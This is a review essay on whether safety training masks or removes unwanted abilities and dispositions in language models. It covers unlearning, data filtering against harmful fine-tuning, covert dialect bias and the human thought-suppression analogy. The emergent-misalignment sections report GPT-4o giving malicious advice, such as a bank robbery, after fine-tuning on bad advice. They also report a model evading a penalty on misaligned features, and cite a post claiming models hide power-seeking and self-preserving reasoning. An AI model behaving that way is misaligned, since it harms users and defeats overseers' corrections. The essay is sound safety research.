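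Lee, Foote and colleagues tested this with three existing methods of unlearning, or training a network to lose an ability. With unlearning alone, the models relearned quickly. After distillation they relearned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a network that had never seen the material. The worst results came from a method that hadn't suppressed multiplication and division very well before distillation. It left the model with 6.8% accuracy on those problems, compared with 1.3% for the best method, so more of the ability remained for the copy to learn.

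Training a fresh network is expensive. A cheaper version damages the old network and then repairs it:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × random noise

The damaged network then learns to copy the undamaged one. The amount of damage is set by α. If α is 0, nothing changes, and as α approaches 1 the old weights disappear. Larger values of α slowed relearning of the unwanted ability, but the repair took longer. At the strongest setting, relearning was as slow as in a network trained from scratch without the unwanted material, and the method used 60 to 80% as much computing as that training. Apparently there is no sharp line between masking an ability and removing it, since a network can lose some traces of the ability and keep others.

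These were small networks and artificial tasks. When Lee, Foote and colleagues tried the version that needs less compute on Gemma-2-2B, using material related to weapons, the model relearned the material more slowly, but its score on a general test fell by nearly five points on average. Some other methods had a similar trade-off in this experiment. Lee, Foote and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used only a tiny fraction as much text as the original pre-training.

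### Models that never saw the material

O'Brien and colleagues made a similar comparison at a larger scale, using models pre-trained on filtered data. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main pre-training stage and 9% from a final stage. Before any further training, the filtered models and those with circuit breaking showed about equally little knowledge of dangerous biology. Circuit breaking worked slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering worked slightly better when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

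The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the dangerous topics. The filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 training steps, or about 300 million tokens, which was more than ten times as long as the other safeguards lasted. If a suppressed model needs less than a tenth of the training that an ignorant model needs to reach the same level of knowledge, the savings are above 90%. By this measure, the suppressed models had kept most of what they had learned.

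Even the filtered models answered correctly when the researchers included a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Circuit breaking often prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. None of the models withstood harmful fine-tuning combined with such passages.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, on the theory that a wrong belief might protect better than no belief. It didn't clearly help, and fine-tuning filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores. One possible reason is that the documents primed the models for biology in general, which helped them guess on the multiple-choice test. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original version, so the researchers used only questions that were hard to guess this way.

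Filtering works less well for bad behaviour than for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues describe two other 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that filtered toxic or otherwise harmful text out of the pre-training data and then gave the models safety training. The filtered models were sometimes less robust to some kinds of disguised request than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues also tested Maini and colleagues' models themselves and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to corrupt by fine-tuning.

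They suspect this is because knowledge is precise. A laboratory technique may appear in only a few documents, and a model that has never read them can't easily work it out. Being rude requires no special information, and a model can learn insults from a few examples or assemble them from ordinary words. A model may also need to understand harmful behaviour in order to avoid it. Both ideas are speculative. If they are right, though, the clearest successes at removal involve abilities and facts, while the propensities discussed here, such as a tendency to insult people, are harder to prevent by keeping a model ignorant.

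### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o on computer code with deliberate security flaws made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that bad advice has the same effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 wrong answers in each of several subjects and then asked it 44 unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, one version trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

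These experiments include a comparison that Ji and colleagues' rebound experiment lacks. Wang and colleagues used the same bad advice to train a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. If safety training had strengthened the tendencies it suppressed, the ordinary version should have become more misaligned.

Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. This time the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one, the opposite of what rebound would predict. They suggest that a model's starting tendencies matter more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers.

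The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had trained the unrestricted GPT-4o to answer every request, so it differed from the ordinary model in more than lacking the suppression. It also gave misaligned answers 7% of the time even before it was trained on bad advice. Learning bad advice also differs from having safety training removed. Even so, neither experiment showed that safety training had made the later misbehaviour worse.

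Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what the bad advice had changed. This tool breaks a network's activity down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at any time. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had increased most after the bad training, and then the ten of those that had the most control over misbehaviour. The strongest corresponds to what they call a toxic persona. Adding it to the activity of the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions made them give fewer.

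In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in four open-weight models. The training that misaligned the models strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Adding a single feature made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of answers, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought misbehaviour nearly back to its normal level. They also traced the features to text in a sample of a million web documents, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful power.

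Safety-trained models seem to retain representations of bad characters from pre-training, and steering shows that these representations can cause bad behaviour. It doesn't show how readily they would become active without steering. A model that behaves badly 62% of the time when steered may not be much disposed to do so otherwise.

Good behaviour can come back just as easily. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned from insecure code and fine-tuned it on harmless examples. After 200 of them, its misbehaviour was fully suppressed. The examples didn't need to have anything to do with ethics or safety. Evidently the bad training had not destroyed the model's earlier good behaviour, just as safety training often fails to destroy what came before it. (The ratio of 200 examples to the original 6,000 isn't a measure of savings, since fewer than 6,000 might have been enough to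 corrupt the model.)

This recovery complicates the idea that a language model has a bad nature to which it always returns. Ji and colleagues' compression argument predicts the recovery, because a few thousand examples of insecure code are very little data compared with everything the model had learned earlier. On their account, a disturbed model returns towards whatever it learned from more data, which may be better or worse than its current behaviour. The unrestricted GPT-4o was also not generally malicious before the bad advice, since its 7% came from a few narrow areas.

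The 200 examples may have masked the misaligned tendency rather than removed it. One sign of this would be a repaired model going wrong again faster than it did the first time. Attempts to prevent the tendency from forming during bad training offer related evidence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a method by Ustaomeroglu and Qu that penalises a model for activating misaligned features. By the second pass through the data, the model had developed the tendency in a way that avoided the penalty. A similar method by Chen and colleagues failed because, during training, the network came to represent the unwanted trait along different directions in its activity.

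The same paper reports better results from taking out the persona directions instead of penalising them. Misalignment had not re-emerged by the second pass through the data. This may be closer to removing the disposition than suppressing it, but the test is much easier than the 10,000 steps of harmful training that O'Brien and colleagues used.

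## Bias that remains after overt bias is trained away

A model trained not to insult a group may still judge its members harshly when a prompt only hints at who they are. This is covert bias, whereas overt bias appears in what the model writes when someone names the group. Several studies have found that models with little overt bias can have a great deal of covert bias.

### The same message in two dialects

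In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used 2,019 pairs of tweets, each matching a tweet in African American English with a version in standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its partner begins "I am so happy". The researchers placed each tweet in a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with "lazy", "intelligent" or other adjectives. The prompts never mentioned race, so any difference within a pair had to come from the dialect. Unpaired tweets gave similar results.

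Researchers tested 12 language models, from small versions of GPT-2 to GPT-4, using adjectives from a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. The models' covert associations with African American English were less favourable than any associations with African Americans those studies had recorded from people. But when the researchers asked about African Americans by name, GPT-4 and several other models chose adjectives more favourable than any people had chosen.

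The dialect also affected the models' decisions. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious occupations, such as cook or guard rather than professor or economist. In an imaginary trial where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, they chose to convict in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose a death sentence over life in prison in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

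A general dislike of non-standard writing doesn't seem to explain these results. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and neither accounted for the stereotypes. Single features of African American English, such as "finna" (meaning "about to"), were enough to evoke the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

The researchers compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was, to see what that training had changed. In the table, strength measures how strongly the model linked stereotypical adjectives with African Americans or their dialect, and favourability runs from −2 to 2.

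| Measure | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Overt stereotypes, strength | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Overt stereotypes, favourability | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert stereotypes, strength | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Covert stereotypes, favourability | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Both overt measures improved significantly, but neither covert measure changed significantly. The table doesn't establish the claim, in Hofmann and colleagues' discussion, that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice. Each average comes from nine prompts, and the difference in covert strength is compatible with a weakening of about 16%, a strengthening of about 60%, or anything in between. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may also differ in ways other than human feedback.

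### Passing explicit tests

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first checked that GPT-4 did well on standard tests of bias. One test consists of questions that can't be answered from the text provided, such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one White, hadn't worked hard enough. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

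They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists infer people's associations from how fast they sort words. A model can't usefully be timed this way, so the researchers gave it a list of words and had it write one of two labels, such as "girl" or "boy", beside each. The score is

bias = (share of the "girl" words that fit the stereotype) + (share of the "boy" words that fit it) − 1

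A bias score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means a perfect stereotype. In one of GPT-4's answers, five of the seven subjects it labelled "girl" were humanities and five of the seven it labelled "boy" were sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. On a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, GPT-4 scored 1 because it labelled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black".

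The full study tested eight models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, all trained on human feedback, for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The models were biased on 19 of the 21. Bai and colleagues report a *t* value of 76.39 for the average bias, but a *t* value grows with the number of prompts, and the study used 33,600. Dividing the *t* value by the square root of that number gives an effect of about 0.42 standard deviations, which is moderate. Race produced the strongest bias, and the larger models tended to be more biased than the smaller ones.

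In a second test, models wrote short profiles of two people, such as Julia and Ben, and then recommended which should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The *t* value of 36.25 corresponds to an effect of about 0.22, or roughly 61 stereotyped decisions out of 100, compared with 50 for an unbiased model. Models refused about 20% of these prompts but never refused the word lists, presumably because the lists looked harmless.

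GPT-4's word associations also predicted its decisions. The odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high when its word list was perfectly stereotyped as when the list showed no bias. However, GPT-4 completed both tasks in the same conversation, so the link may partly reflect consistency with the list it had just written.

In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a blog post about an earlier version of the paper, Jessica (2024) argues that the results are unsurprising. Fine-tuning changes a model's responses to the kinds of input it covers, but there are countless other ways to prompt the model. Researchers have no agreed set of prompts to sample from, so it isn't hard to find some that produce a large effect. She also points out that developers want to keep many associations, including accurate ones about stereotypes and history. She suggests giving more weight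 to tasks that models are likely to do in practice, such as ranking job applications.

Forced choices can also make a slight bias look large. Suppose a model is slightly more inclined to put "joyful" with "white" than with "black". If it always gives its most likely answer, it will choose "white" every time. A score near 100% can therefore reflect a slight preference that runs the same way on nearly every prompt. When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 consider one person at a time, its decisions were less biased, though still not perfectly even.

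### Reading "black" as a colour

All eight models Bai and colleagues tested had already been trained with human feedback, so the study can't show what that training changed. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) used 9,232 prompts to compare Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the part of its training meant to make it helpful and safe. In the explicit prompts, they asked the model whether it agreed with statements linking "black" with guilt, weapons or unpleasant things. In the implicit ones, they asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

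| Stereotyped answers, Llama 3 70B | Before alignment | After alignment | Unbiased level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment nearly eliminated the explicit bias but increased the implicit one. This seems to be because the aligned model treated "black" as a colour unless something pointed clearly to race. When the prompt made it clear that "black" and "white" were colours, the model gave the stereotyped pairing 93.6% of the time, almost the same as before. When the prompt used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the figure was 38.5%, so the model leaned slightly against the stereotype.

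Sun and colleagues checked this inside a smaller model, Llama 3 8B. They recorded its activity while it processed "black" or "white" in an implicit prompt, then inserted that activity into a question about whether a missing word referred to race or colour. Their measure was

race-blind score = change in probability of "colour" − change in probability of "race"

The aligned model scored 0.188, almost the same as when the prompt was plainly about colours (0.189). With racial names it scored −0.345, so it could still represent race. The base model scored −0.022, which means it gave the colour and racial meanings about equal weight. Sun and colleagues conclude that the aligned model's safeguards are triggered only when the model represents race.

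If the model treats "black" as a colour, pairing it with "guilty" may not be racial bias. Black has negative meanings in many English phrases, and a model could learn the association from them. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. That standard is reasonable for judging harm to readers but poor for deciding whether the network has a disposition to disparage Black people, particularly since the model showed no such bias when tested with names.

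The rise from 64.1% to 91.4% could also reflect better instruction following. Base models are worse at following instructions, and a model that often fails to do the task as instructed will score closer to 50% however strong its associations are. Alignment may have revealed an association Llama already had by making it better at the task.

### The opposite of Wegner's mechanism

Sun and colleagues found that the aligned model read "black" as a race less readily than the base model did. If alignment had made race more accessible, as the monitor in ironic process theory does with an unwanted thought, the aligned model should have done so more readily. They attribute the worsened bias to the network representing race too little. A closer human parallel than ironic rebound is someone who suppresses stereotypes whenever she notices that she might be biased, but this time doesn't notice.

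As a remedy, Sun and colleagues tried to make the aligned 8B model more aware of race. They recorded its activity for the phrase "Race: black and white" and used it to replace the activity at "black" and "white" in the implicit prompts. Stereotyped answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The substitution worked best in the early layers and did little or nothing after layer 18.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that used "black" and "white" ambiguously in the question and treated them as races in the answer. This reduced stereotyped answers to 42.4% and also reduced explicit bias. Changing only the early layers preserved many of the improvements, while changing later layers or all of them left the model failing to answer about 17% of the time in one test. One of the sample answers describes unequal treatment at work, so the fine-tuning may have taught the model something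 about discrimination as well as the meaning of "black". Substituting activity avoids that problem but had a smaller effect.

If Sun and colleagues are right about how their remedy works, it leaves the model's link between "black" and revolvers intact but helps the model detect more of the cases in which it should suppress that link. The bias could still appear in the cases the model misses. A simpler explanation is that the model has worse associations with the colour than with the race, so changing the meaning of the word changes the answer without involving any safeguard. Repeating the substitution in the base model would help to decide between the two explanations, since a base model has no safety training to trigger.

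The argument has a further gap because Sun and colleagues measured race-blindness and tested the remedies in a different model from the one whose behaviour needed explaining. The 70B model showed little explicit bias alongside strong implicit bias. The aligned 8B model, which they used for those experiments, gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, so its explicit bias was not low. Something similar may still happen in both models.

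### Tests from 2026

More recent work has repeated the dialect results with other models. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open-weight models on 260 everyday sentences, each in four versions: standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The models judged the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. All ten linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Pidgin did worst overall.

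African American English differs from standard English in both prestige and the race it suggests, so a penalty in the original design could come from either. The Nigerian varieties help separate the two, because Nigerian Standard English suggests a Black speaker but is the prestigious variety in Nigeria. The models preferred it to standard American English when judging tenants and penalised it more as the relationship became closer. Race alone would not predict the preference, and prestige alone would not easily explain why the preference disappeared in closer relationships. One weakness is that a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them.

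In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the tweets from Hofmann and colleagues' matched pairs from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the African American English versions worse, and the gap grew when they saw both versions together. The models could have given both tweets the same rating, so the larger gap isn't just an effect of forcing a choice. The effect of comparison matters in practice because an employer who uses a model to shortlist candidates is asking it to compare them.

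Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in made the bias even worse. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues, who found much less bias when they asked overtly. But Hofmann and colleagues named African Americans, not the dialect. Developers may well have trained models to be careful about African Americans but not about the dialect.

A milder kind of bias appears in what models write. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used 17,479 sets of texts based on real tweets and found that all six models tested tended to continue African American English in standard English. This tendency needn't involve a low opinion of anyone, so it is weaker evidence of prejudice than harsh judgments of the dialect's speakers would be. Directly adjusting the models' internal activity changed the tendency more than instructions or fine-tuning did.

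Abdullah and Orji's models were all open-weight, and the largest model in Kondapally and colleagues' study was DeepSeek-V3, so neither study covers the leading commercial models of 2026, which could be better or worse. In Hofmann and colleagues' study, larger models had less overt bias but more covert bias.

### Masked, untouched or made worse

One interpretation is that training masked a general prejudice, which still shows when race is only implied. On this view, an insult about African Americans and a harsh judgment of a dialect speaker come from the same disposition. To test this, researchers would have to undo the safety training of an overtly fair model, without teaching it any prejudice, and see whether the overt bias returned to its earlier level. The covert bias alone can't show whether training masked the overt bias or removed it, because nothing is masking the covert bias.

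Hofmann and colleagues' figures make it unlikely that human feedback created the gap between overt and covert bias. GPT-3's overt stereotypes were 1.37 points more favourable than its covert ones before any human feedback. In GPT-3.5, after human feedback, the gap was 2.08 points. RoBERTa and T5, two older models trained without human feedback, also combined very favourable overt stereotypes with very unfavourable covert ones. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers had filtered blatant racism out of the training text but left subtler racism in. If so, some of the overt bias never formed, which left less for later training to mask.

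Abdullah and Orji cite a 2026 study by Himelstein and colleagues that supports masking more directly. It found biased preferences about demographic groups in the hidden layers of ten models before the models produced any output. As with probes, though, this only hints at how the models would behave without their training.

Perhaps training never addressed the covert bias, because its examples covered only named groups. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common sets of human feedback contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. The lack of any clear change in covert bias between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 fits this explanation, as does the 38.5% in Sun and colleagues' study, where the task was indirect but the names made race obvious. To test the explanation properly, researchers would train one copy of a model on examples that name groups and another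 on examples that only hint at them, then test both copies with groups named and with groups only hinted at.

Kondapally and colleagues carried out part of this test by fine-tuning models to give each African American tweet the same ratings as its standard counterpart. This reduced the bias on some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement didn't hold consistently when the tweets appeared side by side. So covert bias can respond to training that targets it, but the benefit may not extend far beyond the training examples, much as Jessica argues. For dialect, this interpretation has the best support of the three.

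Sun and colleagues tested one network before and after alignment, which is a start toward showing that safety training made the bias worse. But alignment also teaches a model to follow instructions, so the test needs another copy trained to follow instructions without any safety examples. If that copy also gave the stereotyped pairing about 91% of the time, the safety training would not be the cause of the increase.

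Other results suggest that post-training often reduces bias. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, gave 77 models the start of a sentence, such as "We are", and checked the completions for praise of the speaker's own group and hostility to others. Nearly all of the base models showed both, but only some of the models with further training did. These prompts named no particular group, so training can reduce bias even when a prompt doesn't mention one.

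Training could also add bias. Developers who use human feedback often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train the language model. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a finding that reward models tend to score texts in African American English too low and are about 4% less accurate on them on average. A language model trained on such scores would learn to avoid the dialect, and perhaps to treat it less favorably, even without any suppression.

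Even if safety training caused the increase that Sun and colleagues measured, that would be immediate enhancement rather than rebound, because the training was still in effect. Testing for rebound would require undoing the alignment and checking whether bias then exceeded the base model's original 64.1%.

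## Does the human evidence carry over to trained networks?

Someone who has read about thought suppression might expect safety training to have the same result in a language model, stopping the bad behaviour but leaving the tendency behind it in place. The argument for this has four premises:

1. In people, suppression hides a propensity without removing it.
2. Safety training is suppression in the relevant sense.
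3. In trained networks, the underlying representations survive safety training, and the unwanted behaviour returns at small cost.
4. If a behaviour returns at small cost, the suppression never removed the propensity behind it.

If all four are true, safety training masks unwanted propensities and does not remove them.

Premises 1 and 2 rely on an analogy with people, and premises 3 and 4 are about networks. *Is suppressing AI anti patterns making them more dangerous*, a LessWrong forum post, makes the argument about networks informally. It claims that models learn power-seeking and self-preserving reasoning in pre-training, and that safety training suppresses the expression of these representations, which "didn't go anywhere".

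### A few minutes of restraint

Premise 1 requires persistence, not rebound. That helps the argument, because the average rebound in thought-suppression experiments is small and may be zero after correction for bias. Persistence has better support. Stereotypes reappeared in people's writing when experimenters made the writers less self-focused, and in people's ratings of a stranger when the raters had to remember a number. These people could evidently still use the stereotypes they had been avoiding.

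But they had been avoiding them for only a few minutes, and nobody would expect a woman to lose a stereotype she has held since childhood by writing one careful essay. Longer efforts might do more. In Mamat and Anderson's study, three days of practice made suppressed fears less upsetting for a while. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) also describes how people who reflect on their intuitive reactions can gradually change them through practice.

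The effect on fears was gone after three months, which is consistent with the propensity persisting. But three days of suppression is short compared with the years some people spend trying to be fair. The premise is well supported only as the claim that brief suppression usually leaves most of a propensity in place.

### Is safety training like holding back a thought?

If suppression means any attempt to stop a disposition from showing, safety training is suppression by definition. But the experiments with people tested the effects of effort and instructions, so premise 2 has to mean that safety training is similar enough to these to have the same result.

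Trained networks differ greatly from people. A person's restraint may fail when she is tired or distracted, but a network uses the same weights for its thousandth refusal as for its first. Safety training also rewards refusals without requiring anything like the monitor in ironic process theory. The training may be more like forming a habit than suppressing a thought. A driver who moves from Britain to France has to concentrate on keeping to the right at first, but after a few months she does it without thinking.

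Millière's account of moral thinking leads to a similar objection. He draws on dual-process theories, which distinguish fast, intuitive reactions from slower thinking that monitors those reactions and can override them. For example, an employee who wants to help an insistent colleague can stop to ask whether helping would break a security rule. Millière argues that an ordinary language model lacks this slower thinking, and that safety training only gives it more reactions, such as refusing familiar kinds of harmful request. When two reactions conflict, the model follows whichever one the prompt's wording activates more strongly.

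Millière accepts something close to the conclusion of the masking argument. He thinks safety training leaves a model's unwanted capacities intact and only makes them harder to reach with ordinary prompts. But if he is right about how the training works, thought suppression is a poor analogy, because a person who holds back a thought overrides a reaction, and the model has no process that could do this. He instead compares safety-trained models to people who follow moral rules of thumb without reflection, an approach that works only in familiar cases.

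Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, may be more like people in this respect, because they could use those steps to check a planned answer against a rule. Millière tried this with DeepSeek's R1 and found that its written reasoning sometimes included a safety concern that had little effect on the answer. He gives only a few examples, from a model released in early 2025, and newer models may check their answers more effectively.

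Several researchers have drawn the analogy with thought suppression, but they were writing about instructions in prompts. Peng and colleagues use ironic process theory to explain their results, while Ramnauth and Scassellati do not claim the full human effect. *Don't Think of the White Bear* takes two explanations of human rebound from psychology, priming and reactance. Priming, where mentioning an idea makes it come to mind more easily, has a plausible counterpart in a network. Reactance is harder to transfer, because it depends on wanting back a freedom that someone has taken away. Safety training doesn't depend on a ban in the prompt, so this work gives premise 2 little support.

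A new habit can mask an old one, so the habit comparison doesn't refute the masking argument. The driver in France may still drift to the left on an empty road early in the morning. But we can't learn how often this happens from experiments with white bears and five-minute essays. We would need studies of people who replaced one habit with another over months or years.

### Representations of harm

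Premise 3 contains two claims, that the representations survive and that the behaviour takes little effort to bring back. The first could be true even of a model with no bad tendencies.

To refuse a request for a racist joke, a model has to recognise the request, so it needs some representation of racist jokes. The same representation lets it flag abuse for a moderator or explain to a historian why a wartime poster is offensive. Researchers should therefore expect to find the representation whether safety training masked the tendency to tell such jokes or removed it. Suppose, for illustration, that they would find it 95% of the time if the tendency was masked and 90% of the time if it was gone. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should, after finding the representation, raise the probability of masking from 50% to only about 51%.

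The network may also make no use of a representation that survives. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand, a network that adds three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, using three internal units:

unit 1 = *i* + *j*

unit 2 = *i* + *j* + *k*

unit 3 = *k*

output = 0 × unit 1 + 1 × unit 2 + 0 × unit 3

If the numbers are 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read *i* + *j* perfectly from unit 1, which suggests that the network adds *i* and *j* first and then adds *k*. But changing unit 1 from 5 to 500 would not change the output.

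The same thing can happen in larger networks. Barez and colleagues point out that some of the information in them may be left over from earlier processing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes a case in networks trained to count objects in images. In the final layer, a probe could accurately read the count from the activity at the objects' positions, but replacing that activity did not affect the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activity did change the answer, although probes could recover little about the count. So failing to find information with a probe is poor evidence that it has been removed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the information may be present in a form too complicated for a simple probe to read.

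Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the information a probe reads differs from the information a model uses. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give wrong answers about whether statements were true, and examined an existing probe for truthfulness. Using a sparse autoencoder, they divided the model's activity into 16,384 features. They ranked the features once by how closely they matched the probe and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

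They then removed features and counted how many answers changed. Removing sets of features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on the size of the set. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

Many of the features that a probe relies on may therefore contribute little to the model's behaviour, although the probe's features still had about six times as much effect as random ones. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between the shared features and the probe's own also narrowed, to 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe's own. Removing the shared features did not make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "true" to "false", and accuracy did not improve.

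Amplifying toxic neurons or adding a toxic persona feature causes bad behaviour, and a defender of premise 3 can cite this in reply. But the researchers had to interfere with the network to produce that behaviour, so the results don't show how the model would behave if someone only lifted the suppression.

The claim that the behaviour returns with little effort is more useful to the argument. It is true of some common kinds of safety training, but some abilities were slow to return after researchers distilled a suppressed model into a fresh network.

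### Broad's steel ring

Premise 4 seems too strong, because many agents are easy to retrain in either direction. In OpenAI's experiments, training on bad advice made GPT-4o misaligned, and a little harmless training made a misaligned version behave well again. If recovering a propensity with little training shows that it was there all along, then the misaligned model had been masking a good character, just as a safety-trained model supposedly masks a bad one.

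In *The Mind and its Place in Nature*, Broad (1925) describes a ring of elastic steel wire that springs back into a circle after being squeezed. Heating the ring to a certain temperature and cooling it in a certain way removes its elasticity, so it stays in whatever shape it is bent into. Reheating it, hammering it and cooling it suitably makes it elastic again.

Broad calls the elasticity a first-order causal characteristic of the ring. The ring also has second-order characteristics, which are dispositions to gain or lose first-order ones. It is disposed to lose its elasticity under one treatment and to regain it under another. Many human dispositions are also second-order. A baby cannot talk or reason, but it has what Broad calls "the power to acquire these powers". Illness may make a good-tempered man irritable, and treatment may restore his good temper.

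Between the two treatments, the ring has lost its elasticity, although a little heating and hammering would restore it. Similarly, safety training might remove a model's disposition to write insults but leave the model prone to reacquire it with further training. If so, the easy return of a behaviour doesn't show that the disposition behind it was there all along.

Another of Broad's ideas might help the defender. We suppose that when a material thing keeps a causal characteristic, some feature of its internal structure also stays the same, and that when the characteristic changes, so does that structure. Researchers could therefore look for the structure behind the insults. In GPT-2, preference training hardly changed the toxic neurons but did change the activity that reached them. So whether the disposition survived depends on whether its basis is just those neurons or the whole route leading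 to them. This is the dispute about intrinsic masks again, and inspecting the weights further is unlikely to settle it.

One could instead ask whether the later training taught the model something new or only brought out what was already there. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if steering or prompting can bring it out, and absent if it requires explicit training. On this definition, a behaviour that returned only after fine-tuning would count as absent, which contradicts premise 4. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the type of training doesn't settle the question, because both training on examples and reinforcement learning may either teach something new or just make an accessible behaviour more likely.

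Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much a model learns during the training. They point out that a latent ability and an absent one can look the same beforehand, and that performance can improve with training in both cases. Their measure is

information absorbed = sum over training examples of (loss on the example before training on it − final loss on new examples)

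Here loss is the number of bits needed to store the correct answer using the model's predictions. Suppose that two models both start with a loss of 2 bits and finish with a loss of 0.2 on new examples. One has losses of 2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 on five successive examples, and the other has losses of 2, 1.7, 1.3, 0.8 and 0.2. The first model has absorbed 2 bits and the second has absorbed 5, so the first apparently had less to learn. (These numbers are invented.)

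But a low total doesn't prove that the ability was latent. Donoway and colleagues show with simplified models that even a single example can resolve much of the uncertainty about an underlying rule. "Insult the user" is a simple rule, and a model that already writes fluent English might learn it almost at once, even if it had never insulted anyone. The total is therefore informative only when compared with the total for a model that never had the behaviour, the same comparison needed for savings in relearning.

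Premise 4 is more plausible if it includes this comparison. If a behaviour returns much more easily than a comparable agent could learn it for the first time, some trace of it probably survived. The same test applies to the ring. If a wire that had never been elastic would need just as much heating and hammering as the ring to become elastic, the ring has kept no trace of its former elasticity.

### Being able to and tending to

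Much of the best evidence that something survives suppression in networks concerns abilities, such as using Korean, multiplying or answering questions about dangerous biology, rather than dispositions. A person can have an ability without the matching disposition, as a pharmacist may know how to poison her neighbours without having any tendency to do so.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that abilities and propensities need different measures. More ability never makes success less likely, so they use a standard formula from educational testing:

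P(success) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here θ is the agent's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the task, *a* controls how sharply success depends on the difference between them, and σ is the function used in the probe formula. A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak, so their formula for propensities multiplies two such curves. Apart from some rescaling, it is

P(success) = σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − θ))

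Here θ is the strength of the propensity, and the agent is likely to succeed only if θ lies between *l* and *u*. With *l* = −1, *u* = 1 and *a* = 2, the product is about 0.78 when θ is 0 but only about 0.02 when θ is 3 or −3.

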